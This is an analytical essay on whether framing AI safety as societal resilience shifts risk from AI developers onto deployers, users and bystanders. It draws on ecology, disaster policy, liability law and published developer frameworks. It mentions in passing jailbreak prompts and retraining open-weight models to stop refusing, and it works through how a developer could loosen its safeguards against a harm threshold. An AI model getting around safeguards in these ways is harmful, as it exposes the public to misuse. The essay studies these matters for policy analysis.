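# Does treating AI safety as resilience shift risk onto users and the organisations that deploy AI?

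## What resilience means and what counts as shifting risk

Resilience is the capacity of a person, organisation or society to withstand a harm, recover from it and adapt to it. In AI safety, the word covers measures that reduce the harm from a given level and spread of AI capability without changing the AI, which researchers also call societal adaptation. For example, a bank rings customers back before it releases a large transfer, in case the voice on the first call was a clone, and a hospital keeps a way of running on paper. An upstream measure instead changes what AI companies build, what their AI can do or who can get it. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has sections on both building societal resilience and technical safeguards.

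An obvious complaint is that the bank and the hospital are doing this work because of something another organisation built. On this view, treating safety as resilience lets AI developers, the organisations that train the models, build what they like while everyone else takes on the work, the cost and the blame. That may well be right, but checking it requires a definition of shifting risk. The concept of resilience gives little help with that definition because it was first developed to describe forests and fish.

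### From forests to societies

In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that his colleagues had conflated. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. Resilience is its ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships between its populations. A system can be high in one and low in the other.

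Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is normally very rare, but it has broken out six times since the early 1700s, and each outbreak destroys most of the mature balsam fir. The forest is very unstable, yet it has lasted for centuries, because the outbreaks stop the fir from crowding out the spruce and birch, and the fir itself grows back. The trout of Lake Michigan, by contrast, seemed stable. Fishermen took around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940 with no obvious sign of trouble, but the fishing had used up the population's capacity to absorb further losses. When the parasitic sea lamprey arrived, the trout collapsed almost to extinction by the 1950s. Holling thought some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey hadn't. He advised keeping options open and expecting surprises, because nobody can predict which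 shock will come.

Resilience in this sense is a property of the system, not of its members. In an outbreak year, the mature fir trees die but the forest survives. An ecologist can disregard the loss of individual trees, but in a society individual losses matter a great deal, because a banking system can easily absorb AI fraud while some pensioners lose their savings.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to technological risk. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) described a conflict between anticipation and resilience. The contrast became central to his 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*. In the chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he defined anticipation as a central authority predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, for example by banning the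 sale of a drug. Resilience means coping with unforeseen dangers once they have appeared and learning to bounce back, for example through an inventive drug industry that can respond to new diseases.

Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy, because the possible harms are endless and resources used to guard against the wrong ones are unavailable when a different one occurs. Anticipation is better only if people know what is coming, when, and how much to do about it, and then do it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, and conceded in the 1979 letter that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond.

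Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" is the part of the theory that bears on risk shifting. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, the sociologist James Short (1990) quotes the rule that the safety of the whole depends on "the risk taking or instability of the parts". With AI, the parts are people and firms. Short objected that the argument adds up benefits and harms across society but pays little attention to who gets which. His objection seems fair. The 1979 letter does say that the real question is "who" will bear what kind of risks, but it mostly compares energy sources and generations.

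Applying the argument to AI raises a further problem. Trial and error makes things safer because somebody learns from the error, and in the letter the pioneers themselves "pay the costs of premature development". If an AI developer runs the trial and a pensioner is harmed by the error, the developer has less reason to learn from it.

### The people in the chain and what they carry

In an invented example, a developer trains a language model, a software company builds a travel assistant on top of it, and a small travel agency puts the assistant on its website. A customer asks whether she and her father need visas, the assistant says no, and border officials turn them back.

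This is an ordinary AI supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same sequence, from a developer to one or more deployers that adapt the model for some purpose, and then to the user. The software company and the travel agency are both deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to others. Everyone after the developer is downstream, including the father, who never used the chatbot. No one in the chain fully understands how the whole thing works.

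Four separate burdens hang on that wrong answer:

- **The duty to act.** Somebody has to make sure that visa answers are right, or that customers check them.
- **The cost of acting.** Staff time, software and testing all cost money, and the party with the duty may not be the party that pays.
- **The loss when safeguards fail.** Here it is two air fares and a holiday.
- **The blame.** The agency may blame the software, the software company may point to its terms of use, and all of them may say that the customer should have rung the embassy.

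A risk shift moves one or more of these from one party to another. They can move separately, so "who is responsible?" is a bad question. Liability, a legal duty to compensate someone who has suffered harm, moves the loss but may not move the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that a model provider made liable for accidents might raise its access fees, in which case the travel agency ends up paying for the provider's liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide the loss between provider and deployer but does nothing for the victim, who never signed it. It also observes that a human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. At the travel agency, that supervisor would be the clerk.

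Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite earlier research which found that the victims of AI incidents, like the father, are often not users of the system. In one of their own examples, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a loss that telling users to be careful does nothing to prevent. They write that the people affected bear the harm, and the organisations that provide or deploy the AI are the ones who can prevent it.

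### Layers of defence, and how work moves between them

Most serious safety work layers several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it is the main reason to want both upstream measures and resilience. Simple arithmetic on these layers also shows how risk can shift without anybody becoming less safe.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts to misuse a model, say to write fraud messages. The developer's filter misses 1% of them, so 100 get through. Downstream defences, such as banks' fraud checks, miss 20% of those. They stop 80 attempts, and 20 succeed. Now the developer loosens the filter, perhaps because customers complained that it blocked harmless requests, and its miss rate rises to 5%.

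| Situation | Attempts past the filter | Downstream miss rate | Stopped downstream | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 | 20 |
| Filter misses 5%, nobody downstream reacts | 500 | 20% | 400 | 100 |
| Filter misses 5%, downstream defences improve | 500 | 4% | 480 | 20 |

If the banks do nothing new, five times as many frauds succeed and the victims bear the extra loss. To hold the total at 20, the banks must cut their miss rate from 20% to 4% and stop 480 attempts instead of 80. The filter then stops 400 fewer attempts and the banks stop 400 more, so the duty and cost of stopping those attempts have moved to the banks, even though the number of successful frauds hasn't changed. The more the filter misses, the lower the banks' miss rate must be. If the filter missed 10%, the banks could miss only 2%.

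All of this multiplies one miss rate by another, which is safe only under a condition that often fails. The correct sum is:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(downstream misses, given that the filter missed)

The 20% in the example must be the banks' miss rate on attempts that have already beaten the filter, which are likely to be the clever ones. A bank that tests its fraud checks on ordinary attempts will measure a lower miss rate. Suppose half of the attempts that get past the filter use a trick that also beats the banks' checks, maybe because the banks bought monitoring software built on the same model. If the filter misses 1% of attempts, the 50 that use the trick all succeed, and so do 20% of the other 50, which makes 60 frauds instead of 20. If the filter misses 5%, 250 of the attempts that get through use the trick. The banks cannot get the total below 250 by putting more effort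 into the same kind of checks, so they cannot take over the developer's work even if they agree to.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the extremes with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if the failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of those failures. A developer would carry out all seven techniques, so the comparison is little help in judging whether a developer's filter and a bank's phone call would fail together. I am guessing without data, but a phone call to a known number does seem to fail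 for different reasons than a text filter does, which is a real argument for resilience.

Layers can also weaken each other through the people who run them. After the September 11 attacks, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards on nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, uses everyday cases to explain the three ways this can happen. One accident can take out every backup, as when damage to a single stretch of a DC-10's fuselage cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. They also take more chances once they feel protected, as a developer would if it relaxed its filter because the banks have good fraud checks. If the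 developer also escapes the consequences, this becomes what economists call moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the harm.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the size of these effects in Sagan's illustration depended heavily on his assumptions. Sagan assumed that each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, which makes a force of six useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force gets much better as it grows, then slowly declines, but never collapses. No public data showed which assumption was right. So it's plausible that downstream defences make developers less careful, but showing this would require evidence of what developers did.

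### Shifted compared with what?

"Resilience shifts risk" can mean that resilience policy gives downstream parties work, that it relieves developers of work, or that the word "resilience" itself causes either of these. People often conflate these claims, which need different evidence.

Downstream parties nearly always get work, so showing that they do proves very little. In the earlier example, the filter misses 1% of attempts. If the banks improve their checks so that they miss 10% of those instead of 20%, they stop 90 attempts and only 10 succeed. The banks do more work, the developer does the same amount as before, and fewer people lose money. A critic who claims that the developer got relief has to show that it did less than it used to, or less than it otherwise would have.

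The claim about the word "resilience" is the hardest to prove, since it requires evidence that another name, such as "preparedness", would have led to a different outcome. Changes in wording can also follow changes in the facts. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) traced how "safety" in AI grew from the engineer's concern with health, property and the environment to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to wellbeing. They attributed much of this growth to changes in the technology. They could trace it only because they started with a fixed definition for comparison.

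Claims that risk has shifted also need a fixed starting point. Social scientists use the word responsibilisation for making individuals or communities answerable for risks that the state or a firm used to manage, so whether it applies depends on who managed the risk before. At the travel agency, a clerk used to answer visa questions. If the website now tells customers to check with the embassy, the duty has moved from the agency to the customer compared with the old arrangement, and the developer is not involved. Compared with a possible law that made developers answer for false output, both the duty and the loss have moved away from the developer. Both descriptions are accurate because they use different starting points.

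Growth makes this worse. Suppose the developer's filter still misses 1% of attempts, but the model becomes so popular that criminals make 50,000 attempts instead of 10,000. Now 500 get through, and the banks must stop 480 to hold successful frauds at 20. Their job has grown sixfold, the same increase as when the developer loosened the filter. The developer has shifted risk if we judge it by the number of attempts it lets through, but not if we judge it by its miss rate. To leave the banks where they were, it would have to cut the miss rate to 0.2%. Many AI harms have no earlier arrangement to compare against. For example, nobody had a duty to check for cloned voices before the technology existed. In such cases the only possible comparison is with an alternative arrangement, and anyone who says risk has been shifted should say which alternative they mean.

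### When downstream is the right place

Shifting risk is sometimes a good idea. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff gave the standard reason in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They argued for strict liability, under which a party pays for harm without proof that it was careless, and held that this liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the same reasoning to AI and adds that, where several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that party to invest too little in prevention.

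The party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost is often downstream of the developer. A travel agency can link to an official visa checker in an afternoon, whereas a developer would have to keep up with the entry rules of every country for every nationality. The developer is better placed to prevent other harms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixing the model is a more reliable way to stop an AI agent from reproducing sensitive training data than asking every downstream company to build its own overlapping safeguard. Leaving a problem to deployers can also be wasteful even when each spends too little to have much reason to complain. If 5,000 deployers each spend £2,000 on a problem that the developer could fix for £1 million, together they spend £9 million more than necessary.

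Asking who can reduce a risk most cheaply identifies who should act but not who should pay, so a developer could fund work that banks are best placed to do. The approach also works only if the party with the duty has the means to carry it out. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users, and that this undermines safety when those responsible lack practical control. Short's old complaint about fairness also still applies, because an efficient arrangement can be as unfair as an inefficient one.

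Any case, whether it concerns flood defences or AI agents in an office, therefore needs the same questions, each against a stated baseline:

1. Who must act?
2. Who pays for it?
3. Who bears the loss when safeguards fail?
4. Who gets the blame?
5. Did anyone openly decide that it should be so?

The last one is easy to overlook. When a parliament debates and passes a duty on banks, voters can see the choice and reverse it if it was a bad one. Much of the allocation of AI risk has happened by default. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures across the layers of an agentic system. Companies often don't disclose the risks either. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. Half of the incidents were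 of a type that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which tend to hurt the company itself, but for only 2% of harms to things like the information ecosystem and democratic processes, which fall on everyone else.

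## Research proposals for societal adaptation to AI

The case for adapting society to AI starts from a prediction that upstream measures will get weaker. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made that prediction in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* and used it to build a framework that later proposals keep citing. They borrowed their distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions deals with the cause of warming and adaptation deals with the warming that still happens. They criticised work on the most advanced AI for dealing mostly with the cause.

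### Why upstream measures weaken

Regulating AI developers gets harder mainly because training models gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing, by one estimate. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator can watch a handful of companies but would struggle to watch thousands, and Bernardi and colleagues think it shouldn't try once the developers include private citizens. They grant that a rule covering only the most capable models of the day might stay workable, but small developers would eventually reach today's dangerous capabilities without being covered by it.

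Some developers also release models without safeguards, as the French company Mistral did with some of its models so that users could test their own. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request, and anyone who has a model's trained parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. People without the parameters can often get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks. Upstream measures also restrict legitimate uses. Keeping virology out of a model's knowledge to hinder bioterrorists also prevents it from helping medical students with the subject.

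More recent work supports this argument. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that people can make an existing model more capable without retraining it, by giving it more computing time per answer or connecting it to tools, a problem that has grown since 2024. One such technique raised a small open-weight model's performance to that of OpenAI's larger o3-mini. A developer that tests its model before release therefore can't foresee everything that others will later build around it.

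Upstream measures are still useful because adaptation needs the time they provide. Even if criminals will get a capability from an open-weight model within the year, a closed developer's safeguards delay them until then. That delay is valuable only if downstream organisations, such as hospitals and software companies, use it to fix their systems. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model gradually, for this reason.

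### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Upstream measures act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the rest. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

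The running example is spear phishing, the use of fake emails tailored to each recipient. In it, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write such emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, gets into the company's files and sells the designs to a foreign state.

To avoid the attack, the manufacturer makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments make the threat of punishment credible. To defend against it, the manufacturer trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspicious emails, and lets only a few people open the sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. To remedy the harm if files are stolen, the manufacturer can keep false documents on its servers that mislead the buyer. Designs are often useless without people who know how to apply them, so the government can also give those people reasons not to work for the buyer.

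All of these tasks fall to the manufacturer or a government, not to the model's developer. The manufacturer had to deal with phishing before AI, but AI makes the emails cheaper and better, and the manufacturer has to handle the increase. The election example is similar. Governments criminalise interference, social media companies check that account holders are human, and in an extreme case a country reruns the election at taxpayers' expense, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

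Adaptation and upstream work overlap more than the framework suggests. One listed defence against losing control to AI decision-makers is heavy investment in making AI systems act as people want. That is work on the AI itself, and developers would do much of it.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by repeating three steps: identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. The first step depends heavily on developers, because they know which models are coming, what those models can do and how customers use them. A hospital can't prepare for a capability it hasn't heard of. The last step can be very slow, as with smoking, which societies took decades to act on after its dangers became widely known.

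### Who acts and who pays

The paper ends with nine recommendations. The table sorts them by who would do the work and who would fund it.

| Recommendation | Who acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and predict AI risks | Academics, auditors, AI companies, governments | Governments fund academics and auditors; AI companies invest in their own practices |
| Build outside scrutiny of AI companies | Policymakers, third-party assessors | Not stated |
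| Set up incident reporting | Governments, with pilots by non-profits | Not stated |
| Release models in stages | AI companies | Not stated |
| Improve public understanding of AI | Educators, governments, journalists | Not stated |
| Punish known harmful uses | Governments | Not stated |
| Use AI for defence | AI companies, with incentives from governments | Governments, by implication |
| Cooperate internationally | Governments | Not stated |
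| Invest in adaptation | Existing and new organisations | Governments, philanthropists, private entities |

Governments have something to do or fund under eight of the nine headings. AI companies have explicit tasks under three, and would also have to give the outside assessors access. This split is fairer than the phishing example suggests. But the paper is vague about money, and its recommendations don't settle who bears the loss when adaptation fails. It mentions compensation schemes only as one possible remedy for cyberattacks, and doesn't name a funder. The framework is therefore compatible with charging the costs to developers or shifting them onto users and the organisations that deploy AI.

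### Untested and underfunded

Two years later, Bengio and colleagues sorted resilience measures into four functions: resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. Against a biological attack, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, health authorities can trace contacts and quarantine the sick, stockpiled vaccines can speed recovery, and governments can then strengthen international rules. The corresponding measures against a cyberattack include requiring a second login check, isolating infected systems and restoring data from offline backups.

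Their definition of resilience includes measures that put pressure on developers, such as third-party audits before deployment. It also includes insurance and liability, which can shift losses toward developers or away from them, depending on how a government designs them. So a policy described as "resilience" can still give developers more to do.

Bengio and colleagues' main finding is that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against AI harms. A measure that works in one place may fail in another with a different language or poorer services, and one organisation's preparations can fail because others are unprepared. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, for example, the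 airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

If developers relax because of defences that nobody has tested, users and bystanders may take on more loss than anyone has calculated.

Bengio and colleagues also expect too little investment, because the benefits are spread widely. Suppose a hospital could spend £100,000 investigating its AI failures and publishing what it learned. It would gain £30,000 from being safer, and 50 other hospitals would gain £10,000 each. The total gain would be £530,000, but the hospital that paid would be £70,000 worse off, so it probably wouldn't do it. Developers suffer only part of the harm that their models cause, so they have limited reason to pay for preventing the rest. They also have limited ability to prevent it, since OpenAI, for example, can't reorganise a hospital's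 computer network.

Funding for societal resilience to AI is small so far. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund holds $2 million. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has awarded up to £4 million in seed grants, of up to £200,000 each, for projects on safeguarding societal systems. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The only very large commitment, a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, also covers other causes. Bengio and colleagues leave open what share of the cost governments should pay.

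The British institute's wider resilience programme studies how people and companies use AI to spot risks such as financial instability caused by autonomous agents, according to Goemans and colleagues. This is mostly the first step of the three-step cycle. The research is useful, and taxpayers fund it, but much more work is needed before a market can withstand AI agents that could destabilise it.

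The *Singapore Consensus*, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff, treats resilience as a research field rather than a spending programme. The 2025 edition had three research areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth, because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention alone was insufficient. Much of the new area concerns monitoring AI companies and their products rather than telling the public to become more resilient. For example, it includes giving outside authorities a view of the powerful models that developers use internally before release.

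But Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. This weakens the claim that resilience only deals with what prevention cannot. Some of the incidents that make resilience look necessary happened because somebody didn't use preventive methods that were already available. Downstream parties are therefore doing work and suffering losses that they would avoid if developers used those methods.

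### Should resilience come first?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than any of these proposals. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that resilience should be the main approach to AI risk, and contrasts it with nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is that downstream defenders have information a model lacks. A persuasive email written for a marketer may be identical to one written for a fraudster, so the model can't distinguish the two uses. An email provider can see who sent the message, how many other people got it and where the links lead. The main defences against phishing therefore belong downstream, where companies have been building them for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper,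 and would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failure would then affect everybody. Resilience is useful under many different forecasts, which is an advantage when experts disagree so badly about AI. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new technology, and this would give society time to adapt.

Attackers don't have to reorganise anything to use AI. A criminal group can adopt a new model the week it comes out, while a hospital has to find the money, consult its lawyers and retrain its staff. If AI spreads slowly through ordinary institutions, their defences will lag behind the attacks. Casper and Mindermann think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. They also report that scientists broadly expect hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos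 Preview to spread and cause disruption within months.

Resilience also relies on surviving the first few failures and learning from them. That is reasonable for phishing, where a failure costs a company some money, but much less so for a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that some harms could become permanent if a society fails, even briefly, to respond.

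Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about phishing and the many other misuses that look innocent given only the information available to the model. Their argument is much weaker for pathogens, because there are few later chances to stop an attack and missing one could cause enormous harm. Even for phishing, they show who should act without establishing who should pay.

### Complement or replacement?

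Nearly everyone else says that adaptation should supplement developers' safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues call it a "crucial complement", and Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, write that governance of models should be "complemented rather than replaced". Such statements are easy to make, though, and a better test is whether a developer could use society's defences as a reason to do less.

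Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how that might work. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an invented developer whose AI assistant could help a novice to cause large-scale harm. The developer pays a team to try to get past its safeguards, measures how long this takes, and then estimates the expected harm in a year:

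R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from each successful attempt. *p(t)* is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R with and without its assistant, and the difference must stay below a threshold. Safeguards help because getting around them uses up an attacker's time.

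Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to safeguards of this kind. But they note that developers might instead argue that AI makes society more robust, so a model is safe overall even if people misuse it. In the formula, societal robustness would reduce *D* or the chance of success.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, there are ten attempted attacks a year and the developer's threshold for added harm is £200 million a year. The government then pays for vaccine stockpiles that halve the damage from a successful attack.

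| Situation | Damage per success | Chance of success without the AI | Chance with the AI | Yearly harm without the AI | Yearly harm with the AI | Harm added by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stockpiles | £1 billion | 1% | 3% | £100m | £300m | £200m |
| With stockpiles, same safeguards | £500m | 1% | 3% | £50m | £150m | £100m |
| With stockpiles, looser safeguards | £500m | 1% | 5% | £50m | £250m | £200m |

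The stockpiles alone cut the yearly harm from £300 million to £150 million. The developer then loosens its safeguards until it reaches its threshold again, which raises the harm to £250 million. People are still safer than they were at the start, but the developer has cancelled two-thirds of the benefit that the government paid for, without breaking any rule. A regulator could prevent this by lowering the threshold as society becomes more robust, or by giving developers credit only for resilience that they fund.

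A developer could also claim credit for its model's defensive uses, such as finding software flaws so that their owners can fix them. Suppose in the first row that the model itself, once released, halved the damage from each success. Yearly harm would be £150 million with the model and £100 million without it, so the model would add only £50 million. This claim is more legitimate because the developer supplied the tool, but it holds only if hospitals, utilities and software companies use the model and fix what it finds. The safety case would therefore depend on work by organisations that never agreed to do it.

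Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published framework makes this argument openly, though both leave some room for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out what a developer should have to show before it handles various dangerous capabilities. For help with known biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. In principle, better DNA screening would help to make that true, but the measures Anthropic lists there are upstream, such as restrictions on what the model will do and protection against theft. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply similar protections more widely and also add a downstream measure by giving policymakers recommendations on early detection and response.

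The policy's overall aim is looser. Anthropic wants the benefits of its models to outweigh their downsides "from the perspective of the world at large", and helping defenders counts as a benefit. An earlier version committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer which paused alone could leave the world less safe. It now separates what it will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic made the change because of competition rather than resilience, but the change still reduces what one developer promises to do by itself. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, analysts at the research centre GovAI welcomed the honesty but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

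OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases the decision to accept a risk on the scale and probability of harm and on whether the safeguards are sufficient. It doesn't specify whether society's defences count, although both scale and probability depend on them. The thresholds for hacking depend on them more directly. A model reaches the second of three tiers if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". If companies harden their systems, the same model might no longer reach that tier, and OpenAI's duties would shrink because of other people's work. That may be sensible, since the model would be less dangerous, but it means that other people's work can replace OpenAI's without anybody deciding that it should. Two frameworks are also too few to show what the industry as a whole does, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated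 one in 2025.

OpenAI has already dropped one upstream commitment in an area where many people look to society for a solution. Its original Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on severe risks, tracked how persuasive its models were. OpenAI removed that category in the 2025 revision, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society should handle many aspects of persuasion, but argued that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The old framework's top threshold described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests, and public education would be a poor defence against that. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, but it still describes its approach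 as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

OpenAI reduced its duty to act on persuasion compared with the first version of its policy. Its stated reason was the definition of severe harm, so this isn't evidence that resilience thinking caused the change. The case shows that a developer can easily drop such work when the commitment is voluntary, and that a legal requirement can bring back at least some of it.

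### Grit is not enough

Giving duties to individuals costs the least, since nobody has to budget for their time. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026), a canvass of 386 experts by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that most thought individual "grit" and adapting after the fact would not be enough. They wanted an "institutions-first" approach. Their proposals included government-mandated independent safety audits before release and a requirement that developers build in pauses that make people reflect before they accept an AI's answer.

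Marc Rotenberg, who directs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that people cannot realistically detect bias, error or misuse in complex systems on their own, so they need courts, regulators and ombudsmen to do it with them. For example, a regulator can compare thousands of an algorithm's loan decisions, while a rejected applicant usually sees only their own. The policy analyst Adam Thierer was much more optimistic, and trusted humanity's "remarkable coping capabilities".

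Even so, the centre proposes many tasks for individuals. They should learn how AI shapes their goals and values, build pauses into their use of it, exercise their minds, maintain friendships in person and spend less time on screens. Most of this is decent advice, but the centre doesn't seem to have considered how much time people have to follow it.

The canvass used a non-random sample, so its percentages describe only the people who answered. About 174 of them (45%) said that humans would be only a little resilient or not resilient at all when AI plays a much larger role in their lives, but that share can't be used to estimate what experts in general believe, even with a margin of error. People who are worried about AI may also have been more willing to take part, and more than 200 respondents cared enough to write essays. For many of the specific reforms, the centre reports only that "a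 share" of the experts supported them. Even a larger and better sample would only measure opinion. To find out whether people cope worse when institutions leave them to manage alone, researchers need cases where that has happened, and disaster policy has several.

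## Disaster policy in the United States and Britain

Social scientists were arguing about who carries the burdens of resilience well before many people applied the word to AI. Governments had adopted resilience as an approach to floods, hurricanes, terrorism and financial crises. In the early 2010s a group of critics, many of them scholars of international relations, concluded that it let the state hand its own work to the public. This charge, known as responsibilisation, closely resembles the complaint about AI developers.

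### The case against resilience policy

In *Resilience as Embedded Neoliberalism* (2013), the political scientist Jonathan Joseph examined a range of policy documents and statements. He found that they stressed individual responsibility in practice, although in theory they were about how systems work, as Holling's forest example was.

Finkenbusch (2022), in *Resilience as the Policing of Critique*, reconstructs how Joseph thinks policymakers get from the claim that the world is complex to the demand that people manage risk themselves. They begin by describing a world that nobody can predict or control. If that is true, the state can't promise to prevent disasters, and people will survive better by learning to adapt. So the government asks them to show initiative instead of looking to the state for help. Someone who accepts the claim about complexity will find this demand reasonable.

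Joseph calls this governmentality, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for ruling people by shaping how they govern themselves. He considers it neoliberal because it fits a wider preference for markets and self-reliance over state provision, and he thinks the "Anglo-Saxon" understanding of resilience fits that preference best. The state still has an active role in this account. In a later book, Joseph described resilience as really a "top-down approach", in which ministers talk about local empowerment while telling people what to do. He applied the argument to international interventions in *Governing Through Failure and Denial* (2016).

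British documents from those years can easily be read as Joseph reads them. The National Security Strategy of 2008 already used the phrase "community resilience", as Mark Neocleous notes in medico international's *Political Imagination*. A British pamphlet, which its author summarised in Global Dashboard's *The self-resilient society*, called citizens and communities, rather than structures and centralised services, the "true source of resilience". The author thought that the government's work on community resilience could become central to the next security strategy. But the Cabinet Office also wrote in 2010 that the government must both make predictable risks less likely and build the resilience to reduce their impact, which suggests that the state had not given up on prevention.

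Brad Evans and Julian Reid are more concerned with the sort of person resilience policy produces than with who prepares for disasters. In their view, the resilient subject has abandoned the "dream of ever achieving security" and learned to embrace danger. Such a person would move the furniture upstairs before a flood without asking why the council allowed houses beside the river. If Evans and Reid are right, the duty to act moves to individuals, and nobody blames the authorities because nobody expects anything of them any more. Testing this would take surveys or interviews about what people expect, since policy documents show only what a government would like them to expect.

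In *The Rise of Resilience after the Financial Crises*, McKeown and Glenn treat resilience as a new phase in the state's longer shift from provider to "enabler and promoter of self-reliance". They point out that the word spread through economic policy after the 2008 crash, alongside welfare cuts, weaker employment rights and privatisation. The British chancellor George Osborne presented his 2014 budget as one for "building a resilient economy", and Jean-Claude Juncker, on a campaign visit to Athens, told the Greeks that he felt their pain and knew their resilience. McKeown and Glenn worry that this makes the public passive, because people who think crises are unavoidable will debate how to recover from the next one instead of challenging the policies that caused the last. In *A social theory of resilience*, McKeown and other co-authors later complained that resilience thinking leaves out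 why some groups are so vulnerable in the first place.

Resilience and austerity arrived together, but that is weak evidence that the idea of resilience led to welfare cuts. A government short of money would probably have made them under any slogan.

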